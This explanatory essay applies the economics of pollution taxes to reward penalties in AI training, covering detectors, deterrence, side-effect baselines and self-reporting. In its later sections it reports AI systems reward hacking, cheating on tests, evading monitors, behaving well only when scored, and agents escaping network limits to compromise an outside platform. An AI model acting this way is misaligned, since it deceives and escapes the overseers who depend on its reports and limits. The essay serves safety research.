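# Pollution taxes as a model for penalising unsafe behaviour in AI training

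## Pollution taxes and reward penalties: the basic ideas

A pollution tax charges a firm for each unit of pollution it emits. Economists recommend it when the pollution creates a negative externality, which is a cost that an action imposes on others and that the actor does not bear. The tax makes the firm pay this cost, which gives it a reason to look for cleaner ways of working.

AI developers use penalties that resemble pollution taxes. Many AI systems learn by trial and error, receiving a numerical score for each attempt at a task. Developers can subtract points when an attempt includes unsafe behaviour, such as deleting files that nobody asked the system to delete. AI researchers have borrowed economists' terms to describe these penalties. Whether the economists' conclusions also apply depends on how closely each part of a pollution tax matches its counterpart in AI training.

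### Pigou's rule

The idea of a pollution tax goes back to the English economist Arthur Pigou. In *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, Pigou compared an investment's return to the investor with its return to society as a whole. Where the two differ, investors acting in their own interest put resources in the wrong places. For example, factory smoke in large towns damaged buildings and vegetables and added to the cost of washing clothes and lighting rooms, but the factory owner did not pay for this. Pigou wrote of "uncharged disservices" and, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, did not use the word "externality". Pigou's remedy was for the state to close the gap between the two returns with "bounties and taxes". Pigou saw an incomplete version of this remedy in the British petrol duty, which motorists paid and the government spent on the roads that their cars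 wore out.

*Toward a Pigouvian State* (2015) gives the modern rule that a firm's tax should equal the harm it imposes on third parties. A tax per unit should equal the marginal damage, which is the harm done by one more unit of pollution.

Suppose a firm emits 10 units of smoke and each unit does damage of 6 to the neighbours, in some unit of money. The firm can abate, meaning lower its emissions at some cost to itself. It uses the cheapest methods first, so the marginal cost rises as it abates more. Suppose this cost rises smoothly and equals a once the firm has abated a units, so that abating a units costs a²/2 in total. Without a tax, the firm abates nothing and the neighbours bear damage of 60.

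Now the government charges 6 per unit. The firm's total bill is its abatement cost plus the tax on whatever it still emits:

a²/2 + 6(10 − a)

The firm's bill is smallest where the marginal cost of abatement equals the tax, at a = 6. The firm therefore abates 6 units at a cost of 18 and pays 24 in tax on the remaining 4. Any further unit would cost more than 6 to abate but only 6 to emit. This level of abatement is also best for society. Abatement costs and remaining damage total 18 + 24 = 42, compared with 60 before the tax and 50 for a complete clean-up. If the government set the tax too low, at 4, the firm would abate only 4 units and the total would be 44, because the firm would still emit two units whose removal would cost less than the harm they do.

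The regulator set the tax at 6 from the damage alone, without needing to know how the firm would abate. The firm could fit a filter, buy better coal or run fewer shifts, and it has an incentive to find the cheapest option. The advantage of the tax is clearer with a second firm whose marginal cost is 2a. Under the same tax, this firm abates 3 units at a cost of 9 and pays 42 on the other 7. If the regulator had instead ordered both firms to cut 6 units, the second firm would have spent 36, and its last unit would have cost 12 to remove, twice the harm that unit did. To write a better order, the regulator would have to study each firm's costs.

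The regulator still has to measure emissions and put a value on the damage. The example also simplifies the problem by assuming that every unit does the same damage. If each further unit did more harm than the one before, the right rate would depend on how much the firms end up emitting, so the regulator would need some idea of their costs to set it.

### Training with a penalised reward

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task and receives a number called the reward. Training then makes behaviour with a high reward more likely. The system's policy is the learned rule it uses to choose actions. In a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns probabilities to possible next words or commands.

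The reward can come from a program, such as one that runs tests on code the system has written. It can also come from a reward model, a learned model that scores outputs and is often trained on human judgements of which answer is better. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, describes the first as teaching judgement against a program and the second as teaching taste against a learned judge.

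Many developers now train by comparing attempts within a group. In the procedure that *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes, the system makes several attempts at the same task, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Actions from attempts above the average become more likely, and actions from attempts below it become less likely.

To discourage unsafe behaviour, the developer replaces the reward R by a penalised reward:

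R − λv

Here v is the measured unsafe behaviour in an attempt, for instance the number of actions that a detector flags, and λ is the penalty rate. Suppose a coding system earns R = 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise. A careful approach succeeds 7 times in 10, while a shortcut that overwrites a user's files succeeds 9 times in 10 but counts as one unsafe act. On average the careful approach scores 0.7 and the shortcut 0.9 − λ, so the careful approach scores higher once λ exceeds 0.2. The 0.2 of reward that the learner gives up by avoiding the shortcut corresponds to a polluter's abatement cost. As in the smoke example, the developer did not have to work out the careful approach in advance.

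Not every change to a reward has this effect. Engineers often add potential-based bonuses for progress, which speed up learning but leave the best policy unchanged. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, places Pigou's tax outside that class because the tax is meant to change the outcome. The monograph's example has two roads. Travel time is always 1 on the first road and x on the second, where x is the share of drivers who use the second. Every driver takes the second road because it is never slower, so everyone's travel time is 1. A toll equal to x, the delay that one more driver causes to the others, sends half the traffic to each road and cuts the average travel time to 0.75.

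Li and Shi supply a current case of a penalty in the training of language models. A set of fixed rules checks every action and subtracts λ for each one that breaks a rule, such as a destructive command. On TerminalBench, where a system works through real commands on a computer, the model trained with the penalty averaged 0.66 violations per attempt, against 3.71 for a model trained on task success alone. It did not get there by standing still, since it took about three times as many productive actions. Task success was statistically equal, at 9.7% with the penalty and 12.2% without, but both figures are so low that they reveal little about what the penalty costs in performance. Better evidence on that point comes from simpler simulated tasks, which the models could do. There violations fell to near zero while success stayed high, although the full method also included credit for compliant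 actions and a few demonstrations of them. (Li and Shi scale the two signals separately before combining them, so R − λv is a simplified picture of their method.)

The same experiments show why the formula needs R. When Li and Shi trained on the penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every run, because the easiest way to break no rule is to do nothing. Developers can also subtract penalties from a reward model's score, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) does for counselling and creative writing.

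### How the parts correspond

The table sets the two cases side by side. The third column notes where each match is loose.

| Pollution tax | Penalised training | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Learner, the system in training | The firm exists before the tax, while training forms the learner |
| Profit | Task reward R | Profit is money, while R is a score on a scale the developer chose |
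| Emissions | Unsafe acts, measured as v | Harm to people outside the training environment appears in v only if the developer puts it there |
| Tax rate | Penalty rate λ | The firm hands over money, while the learner pays nothing |
| Cost of abatement | Task reward lost by acting safely | Some harms are not worth any amount of task reward |
| Technology, the firm's way of producing | Strategy, the system's general way of solving a task | A firm can compare technologies on paper, while training has to try strategies out |
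| Regulator | Developer | The developer also builds the learner and sets its task |

AI safety researchers use "alignment tax" to mean the extra developer time, extra computing power or lost performance that comes with making a system safe, as LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* explains. In the smoke example, this corresponds to the 18 the firm spends on abatement, not the 24 it pays to the government. A high alignment tax is undesirable, whereas a high pollution tax may be exactly right.

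### Externalities in AI research

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early and influential list of research problems, borrowed the term "negative externalities" from economics. It describes a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room, because its reward counts only the box. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can subtract reward for breaking it, but nobody can list and penalise every possible disruption. The paper therefore considers a general penalty on changes to the environment, but notes that a crude version would make the robot resist all change, including changes made by other people. It concludes that side effects are a stand-in for negative externalities, which are what designers really want to avoid, so the robot has no reason to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

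The economics paper *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes "direct alignment", where a system pursues its operator's goals, from "social alignment", where it also takes account of everyone else it affects. Its example is a recommendation system that does exactly what its owner wants by keeping users engaged, but increases political polarisation in the process. The polarisation is an externality in Pigou's sense, and making the system more obedient to its owner would not remove it.

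Several proposals would charge the companies that run AI systems. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) suggested a tax equal to a system's revenue times its degree of misalignment, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a fully misaligned system would keep none of its revenue. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, modelled firms whose AI systems divert computing capacity to an unauthorised task, which raises the risk of a loss common to all firms. Each firm ignores its own contribution to that risk, so it may install too much capacity. But in a numerical example with two sectors, a small charge on capacity in one sector raises human welfare, while a charge in the other lowers it, because the effects spread between sectors through prices. These are ordinary taxes that change what companies invest in and do not change the training reward.

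*LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) applies Pigou's tax during the training of groups of learners that share an environment. It defines an externality as any effect of a learner's actions on others that the learner's own reward does not reflect, and measures it by the total reward the group loses when one learner departs from the best joint behaviour. A "tax planner", which observes the whole environment and everyone's actions, takes a share of each learner's reward and redistributes the proceeds as allowances. The planner is also a learner, and its reward is the sum of all the others' rewards. In Escape Room and Cleanup, two standard test games where selfish learners do badly as a group, the method achieved higher total reward than earlier methods. The theorem behind it leaves out the learners' influence on one another, so the case for the method rests mainly on these experiments.

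Later work has followed the same pattern. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, simulated a learner that travels along a line and can move fast and pollute heavily, move slowly and pollute less, or take a costly detour that cleans up pollution. The pollution harms a second party but does not affect the learner's reward. Without intervention, the learner nearly always chose the fast action. A flat subsidy for the detour changed this behaviour, reducing pollution and raising the two parties' combined reward. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a setting from 0 to 1 for the share of expected harm that each AI agent must bear itself. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) used a similar setting to tax simulated households. Their economy kept both farming and fishing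 with the tax but collapsed into a single activity without it.

In all three of these simulations, and in that of Hua and colleagues, the harm falls on other parties inside the simulation and shows up in their rewards or payoffs, where a planner can add it up. A developer of a single system lacks this advantage because the people whom the deployed system might harm are not in the training environment. The developer has to supply v and λ as a substitute for their losses. The results are therefore evidence that learners respond to Pigouvian charges, but they do not show that a developer can set the right charge.

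### Where training differs from taxation

The textbook firm aims for profit both before and after the tax is introduced. Korinek and Balwit note that economics generally takes an agent's goals as given and asks how to steer it with incentives, whereas AI training has to create the goals. They add that the gap is narrower than it looks, since parents and managers also try to shape what others want. In Pinter's model, the owner also takes the AI system's objective as fixed and cannot simply reward it differently. A developer can change what the system is rewarded for, which is an advantage over the regulator. The disadvantage is that a system no longer faces λ after training, whereas a firm pays the tax for as long as it pollutes. The system's safety then depends on the penalty's lasting effect on its policy.

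The learner also pays nothing. The tax of 24 takes money from the firm, and the government can spend it on the neighbours. In Helou's model, too, one party receives whatever the other gives, so transfers cancel out in total social welfare. A penalty in training has no recipient. It is a number in a calculation, and it matters only where it makes one attempt score differently from another. Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and each loses 0.5 because it contains the same unsafe act. The average also falls by 0.5, so each attempt keeps its position relative to the average and training proceeds as if there were no penalty. A learner that commits the unsafe act in every attempt therefore gets no push away from it, whereas a firm that pollutes in everything it does pays the most tax. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) contains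 a real example of a shared penalty. Its reward deducts 0.05 for every speaking turn, but all attempts in a group share the deduction, so it cancels and does nothing to discourage speaking. A deduction of 0.10 for invalid requests can have an effect because only some attempts incur it.

Units are also a problem. Pigou's rule sets the tax equal to the marginal damage, which works because damage and profit are both measured in money. In training, R may be 1 for a program that passes its tests, but nothing determines how many passing programs would offset a deleted database. A developer can still choose λ, but must judge how to weigh harm against reward, because the size of the harm alone does not determine λ.

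Another difference is that the firm in the example weighs all its options and picks the cheapest, while gradient training adjusts the policy in small steps, using the attempts that the current policy happens to produce. According to *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026), a policy can surpass its present behaviour only by producing attempts that differ from those it already favours. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, for example, Tran and Yu (2026) trained small language models to set prices in a simulated market against a rival that kept undercutting them. A price war would have deterred the rival and would have been profitable, but none of the models learned to wage one, because they rarely tried it. Simpler learners that keep a table of values and try every action did find the price war, though slowly. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into the training, the language models learned to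 wage them, but in three of the four runs they did so mostly in situations like those where the researchers had forced them.

How far this holds for larger models is uncertain. Verma's training runs, on one or a few processors, are consistent with it, and one chapter is titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) cites earlier studies that also found reinforcement learning mostly refined what a model could already do, but reports that a better exploration method can extend what the model can do. Under a penalty, a safe strategy may therefore score higher than the unsafe one and still never replace it, which is one reason raising λ can fail to change a system's strategy.

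Finally, a price lets harm continue when avoiding it would cost more. The firm rightly goes on emitting 4 units, because removing them would cost more than the harm they do. Some unsafe acts should not be open to this kind of trade. Li and Shi give the example of an assistant that resolves a billing dispute by phoning someone who has explicitly declined contact, and they hold that no result, however good, makes such a system fit for use. A very high λ comes close to a prohibition without reaching it. With R between 0 and 1 and λ = 5, no attempt that contains an unsafe act can outscore one that contains none. But training maximises the average score, and a strategy with a 1% chance of one unsafe act loses only 0.05 on average, so it still scores higher if it raises the success rate from 70% to 76%. Korinek and Balwit mention the general reason, which is that no utility function can represent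 preferences that put one thing strictly before another. Amodei and colleagues were already describing a limit on unsafe behaviour rather than a price when they wrote that designers often want a robot to do its task "subject to common-sense constraints".

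## Choosing what to penalise and allowing for what the detector misses

The formula R − λv does not specify what v counts. Economists call the quantity that a government taxes the "base" of the tax. In training, the penalty base is the measured quantity that λ multiplies. A developer has to choose this base, and then allow for the unsafe acts that the measurement misses and the safe acts that it flags by mistake.

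### Taxes on emissions and taxes on output

Pigou's tax falls on pollution itself, but few real environmental taxes do. A petrol tax gives people a reason to drive less, but no reason to fit equipment that cleans the exhaust. *A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry* (Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf, 2001) surveyed environmental taxes around the world and found that most fall on a product or input that tends to accompany emissions. Some European charges on waste water assume one rate of pollution per unit of output for a whole industry, so a firm that cleans up its own process pays as much as before.

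A tax on emissions raises the price of the product, so customers buy less of it, and gives the firm a reason to pollute less for each unit it makes. A tax on output has only the first effect. In Fullerton and colleagues' model economy, introducing a small emissions tax raised welfare by more than twice as much as introducing a small output tax. The difference depended on how easily firms could change their production methods. If pollution per unit of output were fixed, the two taxes would be equivalent.

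Fullerton and colleagues found that when nobody can measure emissions, the best output tax raises the product's price by as much as the ideal emissions tax would have, even though it targets emissions less precisely. In their example, the ideal emissions tax is 24% and emissions amount to half of output, so the output tax should be 12%. Their model leaves out the cost of measuring emissions, so it shows the benefit of better measurement but not whether that benefit exceeds the cost.

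A badly targeted tax can also reduce pollution without bringing in cleaner technology. Aoyama and Silva (2016), in *Abatement Innovation in a Cournot Oligopoly*, modelled a few energy producers that can pay a fixed cost for a more efficient way of removing pollution. If a firm saves nothing by producing energy and removing pollution together, no firm adopts the better technology under an energy tax. With two firms, the best energy tax still cuts emissions by a fifth, but only because the firms produce less energy. Under an emissions tax, firms do adopt the technology if the fixed cost is small enough. An emissions tax is thus usually the better choice, but an energy tax gives the stronger incentive to innovate when the two activities are cheaper together than apart.

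### Outcomes, acts, activity and proxies

In the example of the coding system that can overwrite a user's files, the developer could penalise the harmful outcome (lost data), the unsafe act (a command that overwrites files without permission), activity in general (every command) or a proxy, such as a detector's score for how risky an attempt looks.

A charge on activity resembles an output tax but can work less well. Reducing a factory's output at least reduces its emissions, whereas an AI system that does less may have skipped its safety checks. In the earlier example, the careful approach scored 0.7 on average and the shortcut 0.9. Suppose the careful approach takes 10 commands, the shortcut takes 4, and the charge is 0.02 per command. The scores fall to 0.5 and 0.82, which widens the shortcut's lead from 0.2 to 0.32. In Li and Shi's experiment, a charge on every action would have penalised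 the safer model more heavily because it was more active.

A proxy works as long as the learner cannot lower it without also lowering the harm. Fullerton and colleagues' finding on production methods suggests that a badly chosen proxy is likely to lead to worse results when a system has more ways of doing a task. This is an inference from economics, but language models usually do have many ways of doing a task.

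Penalising the harmful outcome seems closest to Pigou's tax, because the developer need not know which acts lead to harm. But the harm may be rare, or come only after the attempt is over. *PROVE* (2026), a paper on collusion between language models, shows how this affects λ. In its game, a model accepts or rejects a piece of work and earns 10 points for a correct verdict. If a share c of the work is correct, accepting without looking at the evidence earns 10c points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − c), so blind acceptance scores better whenever more than half the work is correct.

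If training also subtracts λ each time the model accepts incorrect work, blind acceptance earns 10c − λ(1 − c). Rejection then scores better only if λ exceeds 5 at c = 0.6, or 80 at c = 0.9. No single λ suits both cases, even though the model behaves the same way in each. *PROVE* adds that c varies between tasks and models and shifts during training, and that with a large λ a few rare events dominate the variation in reward. It uses verified evidence as the training signal instead, so that the reward depends on how the model reached its verdict.

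Rare or delayed harm is a reason to penalise unsafe acts themselves, because every unsafe act then counts, including the many that happen to do no damage. The drawback is that someone has to define the acts in advance, and the definition will have gaps.

According to Fullerton and colleagues, Sweden charges plants without measuring equipment for nitrogen oxides at an assumed emission rate that is higher than typical actual emissions, which gives them a reason to install the equipment. A developer could likewise penalise actions that the detector cannot interpret. No experiment described here tests this, and it would help only if the learner could find a way of doing the same work that the detector can interpret.

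### Baselines for side effects

A factory's emissions have a natural baseline of zero. To penalise side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase in the example from Amodei and colleagues, the developer has to choose a baseline with which to compare the state of the world, because the world changes whatever the robot does.

*Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018), by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, compares baselines for measuring a robot's side effects. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot is penalised for changes that other people make, so it has a reason to prevent them. In one example, it takes food off a conveyor belt so that a person cannot eat it. A second option is to compare the world with what it would have been if the robot had never acted. Suppose the robot is rewarded for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase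 is broken in the baseline, so the robot can collect its reward and then lower its penalty by putting the vase back. The researchers preferred to compare each action with doing nothing at that one step, which gives the robot no reason to put the vase back.

The developer also needs a measure of how far the world has moved from the baseline. One such measure, "relative reachability", is the average loss in how easily the robot can reach each possible state. Moving a vase adds little to this measure because the robot can move it back, while breaking it puts every state with an intact vase out of reach.

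Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). It takes a set of auxiliary goals and penalises an action a in state s in proportion to

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where Qᵢ is how well the system could pursue goal i after the action and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The bars make gains in ability count as much as losses, so the penalty also discourages a system from acquiring more power than its task requires. In small grid worlds it prevented side effects even when the researchers picked the auxiliary goals at random.

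Neither method needs a list of forbidden acts, but both need an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. That estimate is easy to compute in a grid world but hard for a system that works with real people and computers.

### Rewriting the penalties during training

Another response to an incomplete list is to add to it during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* introduced a method that does this, called Dynalize, in October 2026. Dynalize targets reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well.

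Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent attempts, along with their reward-model scores and a label showing which ones training is about to reinforce. It looks for bad habits that the reward model appears to reward, and describes at most one new habit. The habit must appear in attempts at two or more prompts, and a further check discards it if an existing penalty covers it. A smaller model then judges every attempt against the active descriptions, and training subtracts λ = 0.5 from its reward for each one that applies. A penalty lapses once none of the sampled attempts triggers it.

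The researchers tested Dynalize on clinical counselling and creative writing, and compared it with training on the reward model alone. They used a separate benchmark in each field to estimate the true quality of the responses.

| | Reward model alone | Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling: reward-model score late in training | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Counselling: benchmark at its best | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling: benchmark late in training | 3.39 | 3.84 |
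| Writing: reward-model score late in training | 12.19 | 10.93 |
| Writing: benchmark at its best | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Writing: benchmark late in training | 56.0 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the reward-model score kept rising while the benchmark score fell. About 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". With penalties, the reward-model scores were lower and the benchmark scores higher. The model that wrote the penalties also graded the counselling benchmark, which might have favoured Dynalize, but the gap was similar with a different grader (3.59 against 4.05).

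Dynalize can only react to behaviour that has already appeared, so the habit of opening with "Okay" grew just as fast under it until a penalty explicitly covered that habit. The most common habits then persisted at a low rate, while several rarer ones died out. In another experiment, the researchers tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 comparisons that illustrated the bad habits to its original 30,000. Training with the repaired model led to reward hacking again, mostly through different habits. Fullerton and colleagues mention that a tax on one pollutant can similarly lead firms to emit another.

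In conversations with several replies, Dynalize penalises each kind of bad habit once, however many of the replies show it. Repeating the habit adds no penalty, whereas Pigou's tax charges for every unit of pollution. Penalising only once may be acceptable for stylistic faults but would be a poor rule for deleting files. The experiments also concern the quality of replies more than safety. Because the method penalises a behaviour only after it appears, it suits harms that are tolerable during training.

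### The deterrence condition

A penalty applies only to acts that the detector catches. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) is the standard treatment of this problem. It holds that people are deterred from an offence when the expected punishment, which is the size of the punishment times the probability of receiving it, exceeds the gain. A government can therefore make up for rare inspections with heavy fines.

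Suppose an unsafe act earns a reward of 1 and the safe alternative earns 0.6. The detector flags an unsafe act with probability p and wrongly flags a safe one with probability q. After penalties, the average scores are:

unsafe: 1 − λp
safe: 0.6 − λq

The safe act scores higher when 0.6 − λq > 1 − λp. If p is greater than q, this rearranges to

λ > 0.4/(p − q)

False alarms weaken deterrence because they penalise safe behaviour too. If the detector flags safe acts as often as unsafe ones, no penalty can deter unsafe behaviour. The table is for a detector that catches one unsafe act in twenty (p = 0.05).

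| False-alarm rate q | λ must exceed | Average score of the safe act at that λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 13.3 | 0.33 |
| 0.04 | 40 | −1.00 |

In the last row the penalty makes the safe act as good as the unsafe one, but both score −1. A system that does nothing scores 0 if the detector never flags inaction, so training would favour doing nothing. (False alarms are also one cause of over-refusal, where a system declines harmless requests.) For safe work to score above 0, λ must stay below 0.6/q. A penalty can meet this limit and still make the safe act score at least as well as the unsafe one only if the false-alarm rate q is less than 0.6p, which is 3% here.

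Improving the detector helps far more than raising the penalty. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.04, λ only needs to exceed 0.87, and the safe act still earns about 0.57.

Becker's approach of combining rare inspections with heavy fines also works less well in group training than for firms. Take a group of 16 attempts, half of them unsafe, with p = 0.05 and no false alarms. In 66% of such groups the detector catches nothing, and the update makes the unsafe act more likely. The groups with a caught attempt have to outweigh these. They can on average if λ is large enough, but the learner then gets many small updates towards the unsafe act and fewer, much larger ones away from it.

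Some versions of group training prevent heavier penalties from making up for rare detection. In its original form, the procedure that Dynalize builds on also divides each attempt's score by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. (Dynalize omits this step.) In groups where the detector catches nothing, each unsafe attempt then gets +1 and each safe one −1. Where it catches exactly one attempt, a larger λ also spreads the scores out more, which cancels most of the added penalty. The caught attempt's score cannot fall below about −3.9, and the group's eight unsafe attempts average no lower than about −0.26. Across all groups, the update still favours the unsafe act, however large λ is. A developer who relies on heavy penalties for rarely caught acts should therefore check how the training procedure rescales rewards.

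### The argument that penalties favour undetected violations

The deterrence condition treats p as fixed, but p may fall during training because models can learn to avoid detection. With λ = 10 and no false alarms, the penalty in the example deters the behaviour at p = 0.05 but no longer does so once p drops below 0.04.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor detects that it has violated its safety instructions. If breaking the instructions still earns more on average after penalties, training can favour an agent that treats them as obstacles, whereas a well-designed agent would treat them as evidence of what its developers want. A similar argument suggests that training can favour motivated reasoning, in which the agent argues its way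 to a convenient conclusion, even when the reward does not depend on the reasoning.

Baum expects the usual remedies to be insufficient. An agent that can tell safety training from ordinary tasks may learn to follow the rules only in safety training. A better monitor helps but leads to a contest with the agent that developers may not be able to risk losing even once. More training can then make a system less safe, whereas under a sound method it would make the system safer.

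In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show that the effect of penalising detected cheating depends on the task. The penalty can restore honest work on tasks that the system is confident it can solve. On other tasks it can favour concealed cheating, and where the task is impossible and cheating takes little effort, deterrence requires near-certain detection. Cheating on impossible tasks is much harder to deter because the safe act earns nothing. If it earns 0 instead of 0.6 in the formula above, λ has to exceed 20 at p = 0.05, even without false alarms. Hochberg also finds that withdrawing the reward for cheating, or rewarding an honest report that the task cannot be solved, does not always favour concealment. If such a report earned 0.3 in the example, the required λ would fall from 20 to 14.

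The best reply to Baum is that a violation need not benefit the agent. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, point out that courts cannot fine people more than they own, while a developer writes the agent's objective and can make a penalty as large as it likes. In their model, rare random audits deter every type of agent if evidence of the violation survives, the agent cannot learn in advance when an audit will happen, and the penalty can exceed the reward for the task.

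They apply this to the incident that also opens Baum's abstract. In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents expected disqualification at worst, which would lose them only the credit for the task. Most of the tasks they discussed on their message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and stopping earned nothing. If being caught, which happens with probability p, only cancels a reward of 1, an unauthorised attempt earns 1 − p on average, which is never less than the 0 for stopping. On this account, the penalty was too small, and a larger one could have changed the incentive.

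Evidence that models follow rules they understand also counts against the most pessimistic reading of Baum. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave coding agents a specification that conflicted with a test they had to pass. Five of the seven models cheated, in 88% of the matching episodes overall. When the researchers added one sentence stating which requirement had priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. This suggests much of the cheating came from unclear instructions. But an agent that follows clear rules in an office-style task may still break them when much more reward is at stake, as Baum would predict.

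In December, Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is encouraging, but detected cheating can also fall because less of it is caught.

This reply has limits. Gans and Holden show that if an agent loses less by destroying the evidence than it gains from the violation, no penalty or audit frequency deters every type of agent. Stronger audits can also leave the remaining violations better hidden. False alarms also limit how high λ can be set, as the third row of the table showed. Baum's argument therefore shows that λ is no substitute for reliable evidence and that a developer cannot assume a penalty that worked early in training will still work later, but it does not show that penalties must fail.

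*Deviant Machines* (2026), which compares AI misbehaviour with theories of human crime, warns that a penalty may teach evasion unless developers keep the signal they penalise separate from the signal they monitor. A developer could base the penalty on one detector's findings and measure progress with another that never affects the reward. *Deviant Machines* also cautions against taking the analogy with human deterrence too far. Experiments have shown that training against a monitor can change the form of misbehaviour without removing it, but they have not shown that this happens for the same reasons as when people avoid punishment.

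### Behaviour where no penalty applies

Evidence from air-quality monitoring suggests that factories and cities pollute less when they know they are being measured. Many American monitors take a reading only once every six days, on a published schedule. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Eric Zou (2021) used satellite data to compare the air near these monitors on monitored and unmonitored days. Particle pollution was about 1.6% lower on monitored days, and the difference was concentrated in periods when an area risked breaking the federal standard. The average effect is small, but official readings could not have revealed it because they covered only the monitored days.

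Pollution also moves to places where the rules do not apply, which economists call leakage. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2015) found that when countries accepted binding emission limits under the Kyoto Protocol, the carbon embodied in their imports from uncommitted countries rose by about 8% as a result. Countries did not always use taxes to meet these limits, but the incentive to shift production is the same.

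The counterpart in AI would be a model that behaves safely where it expects a penalty and differently elsewhere. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model's outputs. Normal testing cannot distinguish such a model from one that shares its developer's aims, because the two behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

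The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

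The researchers tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap between the two rates grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

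To check that the method measures what it should, the researchers applied it to a model that others had trained to reward-hack. In a test of coding style, that model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, adds that a second model, with a weaker tendency to reward-hack, moved much less.

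This is the best evidence so far that training on rewards can make good behaviour depend on the expected reward. It does not show that every such training run has this effect, or that the released o3, which did have safety training, behaves this way. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to repeat the finding with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The difference may come from the model or the training, but two cases are too few to tell.

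The finding matters to a developer who uses penalties because λ exists only in training. A reward-seeking model that avoids unsafe acts because it expects to lose points loses that reason when it believes nobody is scoring it. Højmark and colleagues add that further penalties may teach a model only what the grader objects to, since a model that correctly guesses the grader's wishes already receives full reward.

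### Reduced penalties for self-reporting

Another way to cope with weak detection is to have offenders report themselves, which Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). If an offender who reports pays slightly less than the expected punishment for staying silent, reporting is the better choice after an offence, and committing the offence remains almost as unattractive as before. The government saves the cost of finding those who report, and they pay a small sum with certainty instead of facing a small risk of paying a large one.

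In the running example, with p = 0.05, λ = 10 and no false alarms, the average penalty for an unreported unsafe act is 0.5. If the developer sets the penalty for a reported act at 0.49, a learner that has acted unsafely gets more reward by reporting it. The unsafe act then yields a net reward of 0.51, still less than the 0.6 for acting safely. Training also becomes steadier, because a penalty of 0.49 on every reported act replaces a penalty of 10 on one act in twenty. The developer learns about nearly all the unsafe acts, whereas the detector alone would find 5% of them.

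The scheme still depends on the detector. If p is only 0.02, the average penalty for not reporting an unsafe act is 0.2, so the charge for a reported act must be below 0.2 to induce any reports. But it must be above 0.4 to make the unsafe act less attractive than the safe one. Gans and Holden find the same conflict after a breach in their model, where leniency cannot achieve both deterrence and disclosure if they require incompatible fines.

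In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), OpenAI tested a version of self-reporting for language models. After the model answered, the researchers asked it for a "confession", a separate account of whether it had followed its instructions. Training rewarded the confession only for honesty, and its contents did not affect the reward for the original answer. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average across these tests, the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

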